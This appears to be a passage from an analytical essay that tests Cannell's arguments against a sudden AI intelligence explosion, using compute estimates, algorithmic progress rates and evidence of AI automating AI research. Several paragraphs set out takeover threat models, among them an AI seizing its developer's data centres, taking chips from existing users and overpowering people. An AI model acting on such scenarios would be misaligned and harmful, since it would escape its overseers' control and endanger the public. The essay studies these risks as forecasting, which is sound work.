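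One data centre now has slightly more computing power than Cannell assumed for the whole world, so an AI could follow his faster schedule without training across scattered machines. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind alone was using 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. An AI that took control of its own developer's machines would therefore have about as much computing power as Cannell assumed for the whole world, and might not have to rent or steal chips from anyone else.

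These times assume that human-level AI takes no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five times that amount and fifty times Cannell's figure for GPT-4. Developers of the leading language models have increased their training compute about fivefold a year since 2020.

In a week, the world's computing power could repeat the largest training run of the time dozens of times. In 2023, Cannell's million chips could do about 60 GPT-4 runs in a week. At the end of 2026, 40 million H100-equivalents can do about 48 Grok 4 runs in a week, or fewer runs of the largest model if a developer has secretly trained something larger. The first level above Grok 4 would take 10 Grok 4 runs, and the second another 100. So an AI that took a leading developer's full effort to train could climb only one level in a week,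 even with every chip in the world. On Colossus 2 alone, the first level above Grok 4 would take 52 days.

This supports Cannell's conclusion only if the first human-level AI takes a lot of computing power to train. If better algorithms make it take little, the times in the table apply, and hardware no longer rules out a thousandfold increase in training compute within a day. A millionfold increase would still take more than ten months using all the world's chips.

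In practice, everything would take longer, because the calculation assumes that chips always run at full speed and every training run succeeds. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies spend a great deal of computing power on experiments to find out which training methods work. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. An AI looking for a better design would also use computing power on designs that failed.

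### Scattered machines, rented chips and faster chips

Cannell named three hardware developments that would make him take foom more seriously. One was a breakthrough in decentralised training, which spreads a single training run across distant machines. The boldest claim is for a Chinese computing network linking 40 cities, switched on in December 2025. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the company Introl, puts the network's claimed efficiency at 98% of a single data centre's. Even if that is true, the network uses about 34,000 miles of optical fibre, which an AI would not have between machines it had hacked around the world.

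The leading companies are still putting more chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre grew from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and the record has doubled every seven months. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee 2025) reported that the largest site could do more than 20 such runs a month. Companies would have less reason to build these sites if scattered chips worked equally well. But the sites make decentralised training less important to Cannell's argument, since one of them can now do what he thought would take the whole world.

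The rental market has grown a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic now get most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cleanview's report on SpaceX's stock-market filing. Contracts like this put more chips up for rent but leave fewer for a new customer who needs them at short notice. At Cannell's price per chip, renting the entire stock of chips in late 2026 would cost close to $1 billion a day, a much bigger obstacle than $20 million.

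Hardware progress is very fast but has not clearly accelerated. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers are producing more chips and more powerful ones. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled because they shifted to more powerful chips. Capacity for running AI agents, which matters if an AI tries to run many copies of itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year. That capacity also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

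Even at these rates, the stock of computing power would barely grow during a foom. A stock that grows 2.6-fold a year grows by less than 2% in a week, so an AI would have to seize its extra computing power from existing users.

Growth over several years gives the next AI more chips to seize, but Cannell argues that it also makes a takeover more difficult, since people with AI tools become harder to overpower. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that defences improve unevenly and that new tools bring new weaknesses. If everyone had an AI assistant that knew all their passwords, people would be more capable, but one successful attack on the assistant could expose them all.

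## Whether better software could bring a sudden leap

Since better algorithms could remove the limits that chips set, Cannell also has to show in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a much better algorithm is unlikely to appear suddenly. He offers only reasons to think that someone or something would already have found it, without a calculation like the one he made for chips.

### What evolution and researchers have already searched

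Cannell argues that evolution searched through circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in several distant lineages. Human researchers then searched much of the same design space faster and also arrived at neural networks. A design good enough for foom would have to lie in an isolated region of that space that both searches missed. It would also have to be fully general and run many orders of magnitude more efficiently on today's chips, which engineers increasingly tailor to neural networks.

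Cannell argues that evolution produces efficient designs by comparing the best laboratory solar cells, which capture 47.6% of the energy in light, with an experiment on the alga *Chlorella* that reached 46.8%. He also defends the human retina, which people often call a blunder because its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells. A commenter replied that this layout makes the optic nerve vulnerable to glaucoma, which octopuses and their relatives cannot get. Neither example is much evidence about general intelligence, which Yudkowsky thinks is too recent for evolution to have refined.

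Cannell makes a large concession in a footnote, where he says he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (a few OOM, or orders of magnitude, could be a factor of a thousand). He thinks developers will need much of that improvement just to reach powerful AGI. So he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about when the gains will be used, and a foom becomes easier if most of them are still unused when AI reaches human level.

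Cannell also counts every year without a foom as evidence against one. This evidence is weak so far, because Yudkowsky expects a foom only once AI is good at AI research, and years without one before then fit both views.

### Einstein's brain

One reader pointed out that Einstein was far more productive than an average person with a brain of about the same size, and asked why an AI's software couldn't extend that advantage much further. Cannell answered that the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, so fame exaggerates differences in ability. He also thought the cleverest people are roughly at the limit of what the human brain can do, while harmful mutations hold everyone else back. About 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no sign that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

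Another commenter said that genetic studies have undermined the mutation theory, and that differences in IQ seem to come mostly from many common gene variants that each add a little, as with height. If so, the absence of anyone far smarter than von Neumann doesn't show that intelligence has a ceiling near his level, since even the luckiest person inherits only some of the helpful variants.

The two sides were closer on the size of the gap. The reader was 90% confident that 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more to theoretical physics than 10,000 average scientists, and 60% confident that the same was true for chemistry. Cannell roughly agreed. A tenfold gain on the same hardware would be very valuable, but much smaller than a millionfold gain.

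### The rise of humans over apes

Another commenter argued that if Cannell were right that animal brains are already efficient and that intelligence grows smoothly with computing power, humans should not have pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees.

Cannell attributes humans' advantage over other animals to culture. He regards the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer. An animal learns from about one lifetime of experience and its knowledge dies with it, whereas language gives a child the condensed experience of earlier generations. "In some sense the Foom already occurred", he writes, and he thinks it can occur only once, because a species either accumulates knowledge across generations or does not. He compares this to universal computers, which can all simulate one another and have no higher level of universality to reach. An AI trained on human writing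 starts with human culture, so in his view it can't gain the same advantage again.

Several readers disputed this. One argued that people pass on only what they can put into words, so much of a great scientist's intuition and skill is lost when they die. They added that digital minds could copy everything, and perhaps merge. Cannell agreed that copying is a great advantage, but suggested that the most efficient chips will store what they learn in analog parts, which are hard to read out. The reply was that engineers could train a second chip to imitate the first, and that a few hundred researchers would probably solve the problem in a few years. Cannell largely accepted this.

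Others suggested giving a mind more capacity when its learning levels off, or rewiring half of its visual system for mathematics. Cannell answered that a bigger brain gains little if it still has only one lifetime of data. His critic objected that data for mathematics is unlimited, since a mind can generate its own problems.

Cannell makes a good case that culture was a unique kind of change, but foom would need only a large change of any kind. His critics did not show that copying or merging minds would make them a million times more capable within days.

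### AlphaZero and the small world of Go

Cannell argues that AlphaZero won by using more data, not better software. It trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, but in his view it learned no more from each game than a person would. A few simple rules also describe Go completely, so a small, fast network suits the game and most of a brain's capacity is wasted on it. In the real world, larger networks keep making better predictions, so the brain's size becomes an advantage.

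A commenter who plays Go objected that programs like AlphaZero depend on search. The network suggests moves, and the program looks ahead through many continuations. Without search, the commenter said, such networks play like strong amateurs and lose every game to top professionals. Cannell replied that a leading chess network was nearly superhuman without search. The commenter tested a chess network without search against a modest chess program. The network outplayed its opponent but blundered in a winning position and drew. Someone else pointed out that much stronger networks were available.

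The same critic argued that simple rules don't make a task simple to master. Modern encryption, for example, relies on problems that take a few lines to describe but that even a superintelligence might never solve. Cannell replied that he meant the computation needed to predict what a move will do, which is tiny in Go. He said that searching far ahead is much less useful in an uncertain and partly unknown world, and asked why small networks with search had not already produced general intelligence.

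Another reader brought up Dota 2, a far more complicated video game at which AI also became superhuman. Cannell answered that one cheap processor core can simulate that game's world perfectly, and proposed driving as a better test.

Cannell underrates how hard Go is, but he is right that AlphaZero learned so quickly because it could practise millions of times and find out at once whether it had won. The case for foom depends heavily on how far AI research resembles Go in this respect. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but testing a new way to train a large model may take weeks.

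### Byrnes's case for a new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who had rejected Cannell's model of wires, made a new case for a sudden leap in a 2025 essay. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a more brain-like kind of algorithm will. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million similar units running one learning algorithm. Nobody knows how that algorithm works. It can't be very complicated, because its instructions have to fit in a small genome, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

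Both men admire the brain's design. Cannell thinks researchers have already rediscovered its essentials, but Byrnes disagrees. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI with a brain-like design would take a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. The largest of those took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts his guess at about 3 × 10^21, far below Cannell's lowest estimate of 10^24. The million chips in Cannell's calculation could do that much computation in three seconds.

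Once the new approach produces anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take no more than about 30 person-years of further research. He estimates that the approach would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years. That transition would count as foom in Cannell's sense only at the fast end of the range. It also wouldn't require an AI to improve itself, since human researchers could do the research.

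Commenters on the essay noted that several rival designs roughly match the transformer, the standard design for language models, but none greatly exceeds it. They took this as a sign that most gains come from scale, though one reader suggested all these designs might share a limitation. Another calculated that storing 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes of memory. That is thousands of times more than a gaming graphics chip has, and Byrnes expects one such chip to be enough.

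Byrnes also argued that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. He noted that suitcases went without wheels for decades, and suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might have an elegant proof that nobody had found. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. This supports his point about hidden ideas, but it is some evidence against his view that imitating human text limits language models to roughly what people already know.

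### A hundredfold gain in a year

The two readers who expected a large gain, but one slower than foom, also described how it could happen. One imagined OpenAI or DeepMind building an AI as good at AI research as the company's staff, then running enough varied copies to match whole teams. The copies could read every paper and share what they learned, and they would spend much of their time building better AI researchers. Cannell said the start of this scenario sounded almost like something he would write.

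The other gave numerical estimates. Each of the first few generations would take a few months and be less than twice as good as the last. Software alone might yield a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before progress had to wait for hardware, with a central guess of about 100-fold over 6 to 12 months. A 100-fold gain takes nearly seven doublings, so the pace would have to rise to one doubling every four to eight weeks. Some foom stories involve a gain of 10,000-fold or more in the first few days.

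The slower version also gives more warning, because people would take part in each generation and know what was happening. The two commenters wanted them to watch for any discovery that could make the process much faster. A third commenter favoured researcher Tom Davidson's economic model, in which AI goes from doing perhaps 20% of the work to all of it over a few years.

### How fast software is improving

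*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Only part of this comes from software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. The rate depends heavily on the test. Earlier research found costs falling about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and threefold on another.

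In a comment in 2023, Cannell had written that essentially all recent progress came from hardware. The threefold figure suggests that he underestimated software. But it describes gradual progress, as he predicted, and gradual progress at this rate is far too slow for foom:

| Rate of improvement | Gain in one week | Time for a 100-fold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year (algorithms) | 2% | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
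| 13-fold a year (total cost) | 5% | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 100-fold a year (slow end of the commenters' guess) | 9% | 1 year | 3 years |

The first two rates are for the cost of running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different speed.

Capability has grown quickly too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length now doubles every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, or grows about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace earlier in 2026, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026. Progress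 has therefore been less smooth than Cannell's argument suggests, although a faster trend over several years is still very different from a sudden leap.

### AI systems doing AI research

For a foom, these rates would have to jump once AI did the research itself. AI was already doing much of it by late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how this affected the pace of progress there, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further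 acceleration.

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. A 100-fold gain in a year would require roughly four times the old pace, which no longer sounds far-fetched, while a millionfold gain in a week would require about 650 times.

Davidson responded to METR's findings in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026). He wrote that he now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. For AI progress to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, a more capable AI must do much more research, the extra research must produce more progress, and that progress must make the next AI capable enough to continue the cycle. A shortage of computing power for experiments had not prevented a doubling of speed, but could still hold back larger gains. Epoch AI's *The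 future of AI* describes another possible limit from a July 2026 report. Even millions of automated researchers might be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

AI is most helpful where success is easy to measure. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight.

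Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the human technique. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The company Prime Intellect had a similar result in August 2026, when it asked models without internet access to improve a training method. The successful runs combined ideas close to published ones, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

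Judgement is also a weak point. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic is more optimistic about its own models. According to The Decoder, the company said that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research, but that full recursive self-improvement had not been achieved.

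These results support Cannell's argument. AI is speeding up the gradual improvement that he expected, but the tests showed little sign of the radical invention that a sudden leap would require. At the current rate of progress, the results could soon be out of date.

### Human thinking and superhuman proofs

Yudkowsky and his colleagues expect an AI to be free of the biases in human thinking. Cannell replies that models trained on human writing will copy those biases, or as he puts it, "humans in produces humans out". Such models can still go far beyond people, as mathematical results from 2026 show. Fable, for instance, helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

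Cannell told a critic that his model predicts superhuman AGI, "just that it uses and scales predictably with compute", and he never said that imitation would keep AI at the human level. The new proofs fit his prediction. They also support the commenter who had called mathematics an unlimited source of training data, because developers have greatly improved models by training them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers.

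The discoveries are harder to reconcile with Cannell's argument from past searches. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science about how slow any method for solving a basic logic problem must be. Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Experts had looked for a faster method for decades, and their failure turned out to be poor evidence that none existed. However, a faster method for a logic problem is not a better way to learn, and it does not make a millionfold improvement in AI likely.
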